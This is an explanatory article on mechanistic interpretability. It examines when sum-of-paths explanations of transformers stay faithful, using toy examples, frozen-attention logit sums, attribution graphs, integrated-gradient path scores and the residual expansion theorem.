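# When explanations of transformers as sums of paths stay faithful

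## What a path-sum explanation claims

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind present-day language models. It takes a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a score for every token that might come next. Mechanistic interpretability studies how the network's internal parts produce these scores. One type of explanation, called a path-sum explanation, describes a score as the sum of contributions from separate routes through the network's layers. It nearly always includes only the short or simple routes.

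A sum of paths is appealing because people can study it one term at a time, but dropping terms can make the explanation misleading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys interpretability for its use in AI safety and lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks. An explanation that omits most paths is partial, so its value depends on whether people can tell when the omission is harmless.

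### The parts of a transformer

The usual description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. Each module then takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it. At any depth the stream is therefore the embedding plus all earlier outputs, and a later module can remove something only by adding its negative.

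Modules are either attention heads or MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An attention head moves information between positions. Its attention pattern sets how much weight each earlier position gets, and a fixed linear map sets what the head copies from those positions and how it writes the copy into the stream. An MLP works on each position separately. It projects the stream into a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function to every entry and projects the result back down. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

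Before each module reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector by a factor that depends on all of its entries. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2, a small, older model used in much of this research, has 768 numbers per stream, 12 layers with 12 heads each, and 50,257 logits (Taylor, 2024, *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*).

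Adding up the outputs is linear. The nonlinearity comes from the attention patterns, the MLPs' activation functions and the normalisation. Taylor shows that an attention block becomes linear once we record its attention pattern and hold it fixed, which is called freezing.

### Paths, truncation and remainder

Each module adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so a signal can reach the next layer through the module or around it, along the skip connection. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) describes image-recognition networks of the same additive design as collections of paths. A path either enters or skips each module, and its length is the number of modules it enters. Two modules give four paths, and each further module doubles the count.

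If every module were linear, the network would equal the sum of its paths. A linear module satisfies f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), so signals from different paths never mix. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, write out this case as a sum with one term for each subset of the modules. Truncating the sum means keeping only some of its terms, such as those of length two or less. The remainder is the network's output minus the sum of the kept terms. In a linear network, it consists only of the dropped paths. In a nonlinear network, it also includes the effects of signals mixing inside modules, even when there are only two modules.

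### A case with two modules

Let the stream be a single number x, let the first module be f₁(x) = 0.5x and let the second be f₂(u) = 0.2u². The output is

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)).

At x = 1 the second module receives 1.5 and returns 0.45, so the true output is 1.95. Sending the signal down each path separately gives:

| Path | Length | Contribution at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| skip both modules | 0 | 1.00 |
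| f₁ only | 1 | 0.50 |
| f₂ only | 1 | 0.20 |
| f₁, then f₂ | 2 | 0.05 |
| sum of the paths | | 1.75 |

The table includes every path, but the sum still falls short by 0.20 because f₂ squares its input. Expanding 0.2(x + f₁)² gives 0.2x² + 0.2f₁² + 0.4·x·f₁. The first two terms are the two paths through f₂. The last term exists only because both signals arrive at f₂ together, and it belongs to neither path. It is an interaction term, the part of a joint effect that remains after the separate effects are subtracted. Chen and colleagues encounter the same problem in a general two-block network, whose last term does not split into a share for the embedding and a share for the first block.

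The scores can be made to add up exactly to the output, a property called completeness, in more than one way. If the long path's contribution is defined as whatever f₁ adds to the output of f₂, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 and the total is exactly 1.95. Leaving the long path at 0.05 and crediting the interaction to the path through f₂ alone, which then carries 0.40, gives the same total. The long path's score differs by a factor of five between the two versions, so an exact total is weak evidence that the individual scores mean anything.

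The gap between the true output and the path sum also changes in size. If the first module is doubled, so that f₁(x) = x, the true output becomes 2.80 and the path sum 2.40, so the gap grows to 0.40. With the original modules, the gap is about 1% of the output at x = 0.1, 10% at x = 1 and a third at x = 10, so checking the path sum only on small inputs would not reveal the problem.

### Ablation and patching

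Researchers test such sums by ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input. Setting f₁ to zero in the example lowers the output from 1.95 to 1.20, a drop of 0.75. The two paths through f₁ contribute only 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55, so the path sum underestimates the drop by the same 0.20 as before.

Activation patching runs the model on one prompt while setting a component to the value it takes on another. Noising starts from the prompt of interest, called the clean prompt, and inserts a value from a contrasting prompt. Denoising starts from the contrasting prompt and inserts the clean value. Suppose x = 1 is the clean prompt and x = 0 is the contrast. Noising f₁ lowers the output by 0.75, and denoising it raises the output by 0.55. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a single component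 the noising effect always equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term, which is 0.20 here. This term equals the gap in the path sum because the contrast is zero. With another contrasting prompt, the two numbers would generally differ.

### Path length, interaction order and degree

Papers in this area use "low-order" and "higher-order" to mean different things. When Elhage and colleagues measure the nth-order terms of a small model, n is the path length, or the number of attention heads a signal passes through in succession. Chen and colleagues choose an order k, the degree at which they cut off a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function with a polynomial. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "higher-order" to describe interactions among groups of components.

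- Path length is the number of modules a path enters.
- Interaction order is the number of components that someone must change together for a given effect to appear.
- Degree is the number of input variables multiplied together in one term of a polynomial, counting repeats.

These come apart easily. Three linear modules in a row make a path of length three, but the result is still of degree one in the input. In the other direction, a short path can hold an interaction of high degree. Take four inputs a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and a function that returns 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d, and 0 otherwise. As a polynomial it is

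(1 − ab)(1 − cd)/4 = (1 − ab − cd + abcd)/4.

The last term, abcd, has degree four. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses this function as a test case and notes that an MLP with a single layer can compute it. In that MLP, abcd lies on a path of length one, so an explanation that keeps every path up to length one is exact, while one that keeps only the terms up to degree two drops abcd and is off by a quarter on all sixteen inputs.

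| Term | Path length | Interaction order | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| signal through three linear modules in a row | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| abcd inside one MLP | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.4·x·f₁(x) in the two-module case | none of its own | 2 | 2 |

The interaction orders in the table count how many modules must be on before a term appears, starting with all modules off. If we start from the intact network instead, interaction order matters most where components can substitute for one another. Ablating one head may change little because others compensate (self-repair), and the effect appears only when several are ablated together.

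Real attention heads resemble the second row more than the first. A head computes an attention weight from a product of the stream vectors at the current position and an earlier one, and multiplies the content it copies by that weight. Even ignoring the softmax that turns scores into weights, a single head therefore multiplies three stream vectors together. Evidence that long paths contribute little is thus not evidence that the function is close to linear or that components act independently.

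### Agreement on ordinary inputs, under intervention and on rare inputs

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation predicts what the model does, including under intervention. Many papers use the word more narrowly. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) defines it as the degree to which a circuit replicates the full model's performance. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out one task. It resembles a truncated path sum, but its components recompute their outputs after the experimenter replaces everything around them, while a path sum adds up separate terms. Most of the evidence on faithfulness concerns circuits.

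The easiest test is whether the explanation gives the model's output on typical prompts. This test is weak because different explanations can pass it. The blog post *How far can observation take us* describes a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained to compute XOR (true if exactly one of two inputs is true). Several different subcircuits gave the right answer on all four possible inputs. Adding noise did not distinguish the best two candidates, and neither did using inputs far outside the usual range, such as 10 in place of 1.

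Circuit scores can also mislead because running a circuit by itself means ablating everything outside it, which gives its components inputs that the intact model would never supply. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that automated search had found in language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better score on the usual measure matched the model's answers less often on unseen prompts. Some of these reversals may occur because the score compares whole probability distributions, while the check compares final answers. But restoring selected signals from the intact model eliminated 96 of 100 selected reversals, which suggests that the ablation is a real cause.

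Agreement under intervention is a stricter test, which requires that changing the same component in the model and in the explanation change both outputs in the same way. A follow-up post, *Poking and editing the circuits*, applied this test to two XOR subcircuits that had tied on every observational test, and found that one followed the full network more closely. In a starker case, researchers hand-built a network that computes the four-input function above in two steps, with the first layer detecting the two differences and the second combining them. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse substitute for the MLPs whose early units can write directly to later layers. The transcoder reproduced the network perfectly on all sixteen inputs with no second-layer units active. In this explanation, the answer is computed from the inputs in one step, as a sum of short paths. But cutting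 the link between the two layers of the real network destroys the answer, which the one-step explanation does not predict.

One commenter on the work wrote that unfaithfulness concerned him only so far as it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers replied that two different mechanisms can agree even on those inputs, and that the substitute is meant to teach how the model solved the task. For safety work the two positions differ less than they seem to, because a wrong mechanism often causes wrong predictions. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a network that takes absolute values, and repeated one data point in the training set. The transcoder developed a special unit for that point, although the network treats it like any other. Olah calls the note very preliminary, but he worries more generally that such a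 substitute can have low error on ordinary data and generalise differently from the original network elsewhere.

A circuit that matches the full model well on average can still diverge from it on rare inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits on a million pairs of inputs each. One was the circuit GPT-2 uses to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives an object. Its divergence from the full model averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 at worst, where zero is perfect agreement. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and the authors suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They paired inputs more freely than the circuit's discoverers had, which made the test harsher, but the sentences were harmless and came from the original task.

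Random sampling is of limited help with such cases because it can bound a high percentile of the divergence but not the divergence on the worst input. The same paper calculates that about 1,050 independent samples are enough to put a fairly tight upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. For the 99.9th percentile, with a tighter margin and 99.9% confidence, about 31,000 are needed.

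Anyone using a truncated path sum therefore has to work out which omitted terms are small, on which inputs, and how to tell. In the two-module case, we know from algebra that the missing term is 0.4·x·f₁(x), which is negligible as long as x stays close to zero. Nobody has such a formula for GPT-2, with its 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so the remainder has to be bounded or measured.

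## Exact sums over paths and what they hold fixed

There are two ways to write a path sum with no remainder. One is to freeze the network's nonlinear parts at their values on a given input, so that everything left is linear. The other is to integrate gradients by moving the input in small steps from a baseline to its actual value and adding up the change that travels along each path. Both give an exact total on any input, but predictions based on that sum can still be wrong.

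In the two-module case, the second module receives u = 1.5 at x = 1. Its output, 0.2u², is u multiplied by a factor of 0.2u, which is 0.3 here. Freezing that factor at 0.3 makes the module linear, and the four paths then contribute 1.00, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, which add up to exactly 1.95. Integrating gradients from a baseline of zero gives the same four numbers. Both methods hide the interaction term of 0.20 by splitting it equally between the path through f₂ alone and the path through both modules. As a result, the paths through f₁ total 0.65, although ablating f₁ lowers the output by 0.75.

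### The sum for an attention-only model

Elhage and colleagues derived the frozen sum in 2021 for small transformers with attention heads but no MLPs, ignoring normalisation and bias terms. Let t be the input tokens, E the embedding matrix and U the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. A head with attention pattern A and a fixed linear map C, its copying matrix, reads the stream x and writes AxC.

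After one layer, the stream is tE plus a term A₁tEC₁ for each head. A second-layer head reads this whole sum, so its output splits into a part from the embeddings and a part from each first-layer head. Multiplying by U gives the logits as a sum of four kinds of term:

| Route | Term | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| direct path | tEU | 0 |
| one first-layer head | A₁tEC₁U | 1 |
| one second-layer head | A₂tEC₂U | 1 |
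| a first-layer head, then a second-layer head | A₂A₁tEC₁C₂U | 2 |

With 12 heads in each layer, the sum has 169 terms: one direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 terms for two heads in series.

The direct path depends only on the current token, so it can express only which tokens tend to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A single-head term from the first layer links an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. The attention pattern depends on the earlier and current tokens, and the copying matrix links the earlier token to the next one. Because the head multiplies these two factors, it cannot treat every combination of three tokens separately. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.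 This supports the expansion, because it led them to mistakes that are hard to understand from the model's behaviour alone.

Elhage and colleagues call two heads in series a virtual attention head. It has its own attention pattern, A₂A₁, and its own copying matrix, C₁C₂. If one head attends to the subject of a clause and another to the previous clause, the virtual head can attend to the subject of the previous clause.

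The sum over paths is exact only when the attention patterns are frozen. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens, but the sum leaves out how the patterns were computed.

### Query, key and value composition

The attention score for a pair of positions is the product of a query, computed from the stream at the current position, and a key, computed from the stream at an earlier one. A second-layer head can therefore use the output of a first-layer head in three ways:

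- In value composition, the second head copies what the first head wrote. This produces the virtual heads in the logit sum.
- In query composition, the first head's output changes what the second head searches for.
- In key composition, the first head's output changes which searches an earlier position will match.

The scores have a path expansion too. Write the stream at the current position as e + p, where e is the embedding and p is what the first layer added, and the stream at the earlier position as e′ + p′. If M is the matrix with which the head compares them, the score is

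(e + p)M(e′ + p′) = eMe′ + pMe′ + eMp′ + pMp′.

The second term is query composition, the third is key composition, and the fourth involves both. None of the four terms appears in the frozen logit sum, where the finished pattern A₂ replaces them.

Taylor counts ten terms in a two-layer model when the second layer's attention is not frozen and each layer's heads are treated as one block. Three terms involve no composition, three involve one kind of composition, and four combine two or three kinds. Taylor notes that this longer sum is not strictly correct, because the softmax does not act separately on each term.

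### Induction heads

The best-known example of key composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. Take a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. The head predicts "Sally" in three steps:

1. A first-layer head that always attends to the previous token copies "Aunt" into the stream at the position of "Sally".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head searches for positions whose key contains "Aunt". Because of the first step, it finds "Sally".
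3. It copies "Sally" to the current position and raises the logit for "Sally".

Elhage and colleagues checked this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the heads still attended to the right places. Taylor built a version by hand in which the first head attends to the previous token and the second compares vectors with an identity matrix. This was enough to produce the same attention pattern on six random vectors repeated three times.

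The frozen logit sum attributes the prediction to a path of length one, from the token "Sally" through the induction head to the logit. The previous-token head is not on that path, although the mechanism depends on it. Changing the first "Aunt" to "Uncle" while keeping the recorded attention leaves the term for "Sally" unchanged. If attention were recomputed, the same change would remove both the match and the prediction in an idealised induction head.

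Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads contributed little to the performance of a two-layer model. As they point out, this measurement also used frozen attention patterns, so it doesn't cover query and key composition. It therefore doesn't establish that keeping only paths of length zero and one is safe. Freezing the patterns can attribute an interaction between two heads to just one of them.

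### Freezing the whole network

Later methods freeze more to include more of the network. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) writes a complete transformer, including its MLPs, as one linear operator that depends on the input. It freezes the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation. For an activation function φ, it also freezes the ratio φ(z)/z at every unit, so that multiplying z by the ratio gives φ(z). Each layer is then a matrix plus the identity for its skip connection, and multiplying the layers together gives the operator. The operator has one entry for every pair of an input number and an output number, which is nearly ten billion for 128 tokens and GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

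With the bias terms included, the operator exactly reproduces the model's output on the input it was computed from. On other inputs it can be inaccurate, because the frozen ratio is not the slope of the function. In the two-module case, the ratio at u = 1.5 is 0.3, while the slope of 0.2u² there is 0.6, so the frozen module gives only half of the real response to a small change in u. For ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, the ratio and slope agree. They generally differ for the smoother functions used in many language models. Atad and colleagues acknowledge that they chose some of these linear forms for simplicity.

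They also prove a bound on the error when the input changes from X to X + ε. Writing F for the model and T for the operator, the error is at most

‖T‖·‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖.

The second part is the size of the real change in the output, which is also the error from predicting no change. The bound therefore cannot show that the operator does better than predicting no change.

The experimental evidence is better for some models than others. Atad and colleagues masked input tokens in order of estimated importance and measured how far the model's final internal state moved. On the image model DeiT-Base, the best variant of their operator scored above 0.82, while every older way of combining attention patterns scored below 0.6. On the next-token predictor Phi-1.5, a weighted average of attention patterns scored 0.934, and the operator's best score was 0.892. Masking tests which tokens matter,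 but not whether individual terms have the right size.

A second experiment, which came closer to testing prediction, averaged the operator over three examples of a relation, such as the usual workplace of a given occupation, and applied the average to new subjects. On most relations, the averaged operator matched the answers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, more often than an earlier linear method did. For the typical age of people in an occupation, both methods performed close to chance.

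### Attribution graphs and their error terms

The most prominent current tool of this kind is the attribution graph, which shows how a model arrived at one token on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build one by first training a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. Each of its units, called features, is active on few tokens and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researchers then freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values recorded on the prompt. Finally, for each MLP they add a constant, shown in the graph as an error node, equal to the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's imitation of it.

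An edge between two features equals the earlier feature's activity times the total weight of all linear routes between them, through frozen heads and skip connections. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. Every activation and output on the prompt also matches the real model's. Ameisen and colleagues state that this match does not guarantee that the mechanism is the same.

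The match depends on the error nodes, which are not small. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the figure was 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the transcoder and made no corrections, the top prediction matched the original model's on half of the test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident.

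An error node has no incoming edges, so any trace that reaches one stops there. Two scores measure how much this matters:

| Type of transcoder | Share of important inputs that are not errors | Share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| one per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Ameisen and colleagues call the first of these a completeness score, but it doesn't measure whether the graph's total is exact, which it is in both rows. In the better row, 39% of the influence comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret, and the share can be much larger on unusual text. In one test, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

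Short paths in these graphs may come from the transcoder and not from the model. In graphs for one analogy prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with a separate transcoder for each layer and 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer graph moved them all into the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues say that hiding this would be unfaithful if the model really works that way.

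Intervention experiments gave the graph mixed support. Its estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the frozen version and to the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, more in the size of the effects than in their direction. The team suspects that the discrepancies in size arise because normalisation in the frozen version does not respond to the change.

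### Putting attention back into the graph

Because attribution graphs freeze attention, they, like the 2021 logit sum, don't explain why the model attends where it does. When Ameisen and colleagues tried the "Aunt Sally" text on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph had direct edges from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but did not show why the model had attended to that token. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the label "B" in the list of options but did not show how the model had picked out 1945.

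*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) filled part of this gap four months later. It writes the streams at the query and key positions as sums of features and multiplies them out, which gives a term for every pair of features instead of the four terms in the expansion above. It also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge. That calculation would grow exponentially with depth if edges ran through chains of heads, so the method places features at every layer, and each edge crosses only one attention layer. But edges then pass through real MLPs, where attribution is no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand.

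The new terms revealed comparisons that the old graphs left out. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that fairly similar features on the word "banana" fed into both judgements, but through different heads. One group of heads attends when the two properties fit together, and another when they clash. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads shifted their attention and flipped the answer. The two answers differ mostly in which heads attend, which a frozen graph holds fixed.

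In the "Aunt Sally" text, Kamath and colleagues weakened the features for an aunt's or uncle's name in the keys of between 3% and 10% of the heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that other heads normally compensate when some stop attending, a form of self-repair. If they are right, freezing attention also removes this compensation, and a frozen explanation will overstate the effect of removing one head.

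The pairs of features explain a head's scores before the softmax, but after it, the attention to each position also depends on the scores of the others. The method does not automatically find the features that kept the head from attending elsewhere. Error nodes also remain, and in the multiple-choice case they blocked the attempt to trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents ACC++, a method that looks for the low-dimensional signals that make a head attend to a particular pair of tokens, without using a transcoder or patching. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts interpretability tools, has released a graph generator from the OpenMOSS project that includes attention.

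### Integrating gradients along each path

The second kind of exact sum freezes nothing inside the network. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, start from the difference between the output on the real input x and on a baseline input x′, such as a black image. They move the input along the straight line x′ + α(x − x′), with α going from 0 to 1. The total change in the output is the integral of its rate of change along the line:

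Δy = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ dα.

Each term of this sum is the score that an older method, Integrated Gradients, gives to one input. The chain rule then splits every derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ further. It is a sum over all routes from input i to the output, and each route contributes the product of the local derivatives along it. Swapping the sum and the integral gives a score for each path:

C(path) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ (product of the local derivatives along the path) dα.

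The scores of all paths add up to Δy. The score of a unit is the sum of the scores of the paths through it, so the scores also add up consistently at the level of units, layers and larger groups. Liu and colleagues note that the formula is equivalent to "influence paths", which other researchers introduced in 2020. Their own contributions are the consistency across levels and a way to find the strongest paths.

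In a transformer, the derivative of a head's output includes the change in its attention pattern. The previous-token head in the induction example can therefore receive some credit, which it can't when attention patterns are frozen. But how the method divides interactions depends on the choice of baseline and line.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a function of two inputs, d = a + b − ab. A middle unit computes c = ab, and the output unit computes d = a + b − c. Take a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero, so that both inputs equal α along the line:

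| Path | Local derivatives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 |
| b → d | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | b × (−1) = −α | −0.5 |
| b → c → d | a × (−1) = −α | −0.5 |
| total | | 1 |

The method splits the interaction term, −ab = −1, equally between the two inputs, so each gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The split is equal because a and b rise together along the straight line. If a instead rises to 1 before b starts to rise, a gets 1 and b gets 0, and the total is still exact.

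Switching a on while b is off raises the output from 0 to 1, and switching a off while b is on leaves it at 1. The score of 0.5 is the average of these two effects, 1 and 0, and no experiment on a produces it.

### Cancelling paths and the strongest paths

Path scores can show effects that cancel out in unit scores. At a = 1 and b = 2, the same toy function gives the path a → d a score of 1 and the path a → c → d a score of −1. These add up to a score of zero for the unit a, even though setting a to zero raises the output from 1 to 2.

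Liu and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in trained networks. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, one unit was often active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". The 16,384 paths from that unit through the next two layers carried large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. Liu and colleagues then calculated the ratio of the sum of absolute contributions to the net contribution for all units in the layer. In three networks with different random starting weights, this ratio was about three times as large for complete paths as for single connections. In a model of 36 cells of the mouse retina, the sum of absolute contributions was 6.2 times the net output for the median cell.

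A truncated sum that keeps a strong positive path but drops the negative path that cancels it may be further from the full sum than one that drops both. Keeping the strongest paths is therefore not enough to make a truncated sum accurate.

Finding the strongest paths is hard because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. The search by Liu and colleagues builds paths one unit at a time from the input. For each unfinished path, it calculates an upper limit on the absolute score of any completion, and it always extends the path with the highest limit. Once a finished path's absolute score is at least as high as every remaining limit, no remaining path can score higher. In a 12-layer network with about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths, the search found the strongest 100,000 in 11 minutes on a laptop. It has no guaranteed running time, and it does not yet extend to language models at the level of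 individual units, because the derivatives between a single pair of layers in GPT-2 would take up 2.5 terabytes.

The search also does not give the sum of the unlisted paths. In a three-layer digit network with about 1.6 billion paths, fewer than 0.1% of the paths covered half of the output change, but 0.1% is still about 1.6 million paths.

For transformers, the evidence comes from ViT-B/16, an image classifier. Liu and colleagues picked two of its blocks at a time and sorted paths by whether they went through an attention head in each block or skipped the heads. For images of pill bottles, paths that skipped the heads of both blocks 1 and 10 carried nearly all of the output. With blocks 1 and 5, or 5 and 10, paths through the heads of block 5 carried a large share. Paths through a head in both blocks had a small net contribution, but in the two pairs that included block 5, this was because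 positive and negative parts of similar size largely cancelled. The main patterns among these pairs of heads also changed sign between images, so averaging over images can make them look weaker than they are on any single image.

These results do not show that short paths dominate in the classifier, because a path that skips the heads of two blocks can still pass through any number of modules in the other ten.

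### Why an exact total does not establish faithfulness

Completeness requires the path scores to add up to the output, but it does not ensure that a score predicts what happens when someone changes the component it belongs to. Suppose the middle unit of the toy function is changed from c = ab to c = (a + b)/2. At a = b = 1, the middle unit and the output both still equal 1, and the four paths still score 1, 1, −0.5 and −0.5. But if a is then set to zero, the original network returns 1 and the altered one returns 0.5. The activations and path scores were identical before the intervention, so the scores alone cannot predict the response.

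The best defence of the scores is that they are sensible averages. In the toy model they equal the Shapley values from game theory. A path's Shapley value is its average patching effect over all combinations of the other paths being on or off. For a → c → d at a = b = 1, the effect is −1 when the other path through c is on and 0 when it is off, which averages to −0.5. The network's output is 1, but the effects of patching each of the four paths out of the intact network sum to 0, and the effects of switching each on alone sum to 2. Computing exact Shapley values quickly becomes impractical because the number of combinations doubles with every path, whereas gradients take little compute.

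Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Liu and colleagues state that the two methods agree when the output is multilinear in the separate copies of the input that the paths receive, meaning that no copy is multiplied by itself. For the function a²b at a = b = 1, integrated gradients assign two thirds of the output to a and one third to b, while Shapley values assign half to each.

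Liu and colleagues also tested the scores against interventions in the digit network. They patched each of the 100 strongest paths through the unit described above in 3,001 contexts, with various other units set to their baseline values. The effect of patching a path often varied more between contexts than it differed from the path's score. For every combination of image class and output, they also patched all the paths with positive scores together, then all those with negative scores. The combined effects were close to the sums of the scores. This is evidence that the scores are faithful for that unit in that network. The evidence comes from the patching, because the scores would have added up exactly even if they had not matched the effects of patching.

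## Expanding nonlinear layers and measuring the remainder

A path sum can also describe a network with nothing frozen. Signals then mix inside every nonlinear layer, so the path sum must either include that mixing in its terms or leave it in the remainder. Most methods approximate each layer with a Taylor series, which estimates a function's output near a chosen point from its value and derivatives at that point. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how close that point is to the stream the layer receives.

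### The linear case

A linear network needs no approximation. Call each attention layer or MLP a block, and let block i turn the stream x into x + Aᵢx, where Aᵢ is a matrix. Two blocks in a row multiply the stream by

(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁.

The identity matrix I stands for the skip connection, and each of the four terms is one path. With n blocks, each way of picking I or Aᵢ from every bracket gives a path, so there are 2ⁿ paths. Of these, C(n,k) have length k, because there are C(n,k) ways to choose k blocks out of n.

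GPT-2 has 24 blocks, so it has 16,777,216 paths, of which 24 have length one and 2,704,156 have length 12. Counting the 12 heads in each layer separately raises the total to 26¹², or about 10¹⁷.

If the second module in the two-module case returned 0.2u instead of 0.2u², the paths would contribute 1.00, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10 at x = 1. Their sum, 1.80, would equal the output exactly.

### Why nonlinear blocks break the sum

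It is easy to carry this result over to networks where it does not hold. The blog post *The residual expansion* proposed writing a transformer's output as a sum of nonlinear paths, and describing a circuit as a small number of them. For one layer with an attention block a and an MLP m, the stream at the end is

x + a(x) + m(x + a(x)).

The proposed sum replaced the last term with m(x) + m(a(x)). A commenter pointed out that this is wrong because m is nonlinear. The post's author agreed and added a notice that the mathematics was incorrect.

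Three ordinary parts of a transformer cause the failure:

- An activation function such as ReLU responds to the total. ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3.
- A bias is a constant that a layer adds once. Applying the layer to two signals separately adds it twice.
- Normalisation removes the overall size of the stream. Two identical signals together give the same normalised vector as one of them alone, while normalising them separately and adding gives twice that vector.

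The same discussion on *The residual expansion* included two correct descriptions, neither of which implies the faulty claim that the output is a sum of separate path functions. In the factorised view, the residual stream at any depth is the sum of all earlier outputs. In the treeified view, every path gets its own copies of the modules it enters, so an experimenter can change the signal along one path without changing the others.

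### Two ways of counting paths

The literature gives two different counts for the same network. Unrolling three blocks, as Veit and colleagues do, gives

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))).

The input y₀ appears eight times on the right-hand side, once for each way of entering or skipping the three blocks. Veit and colleagues count these appearances and get 2ⁿ for n blocks. But the right-hand side has only four summands, one for the input and one for each block, and only these add up to the output. Chen and colleagues (2024) count the summands, so they describe the number of forward paths as growing linearly with depth.

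The network's derivative does split exactly into a sum of 2ⁿ terms, one for each path. By the chain rule, it is the product of the brackets I + Dᵢ, where Dᵢ is the derivative of block i at the stream it actually received, and multiplying out the brackets gives the sum. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the gradients Veit and colleagues measured along single paths are individual terms of the expanded product.

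In the two-module case at x = 1, the derivative terms are 1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. Their sum is 2.4, which is the slope of the output, not its value of 1.95. The terms also depend on one another. Without f₁, the second module would receive 1 instead of 1.5, and its own term would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. The number of paths is therefore not evidence that they act independently. Veit and colleagues tested independence separately by deleting blocks.

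### The Residual Expansion Theorem

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, worked out what replaces the path sum when blocks are nonlinear. They multiply each block's output by a number λ, so that block i turns z into z + λFᵢ(z), and then sort the result by powers of λ. Their Residual Expansion Theorem gives the stream after n blocks as

R(z) = z + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + O(λ³).

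The second sum runs over all pairs of blocks with i before j. Fⱼ′(z) is the matrix of derivatives of block j at z, and O(λ³) stands for the terms that shrink at least as fast as λ³ as λ goes to zero.

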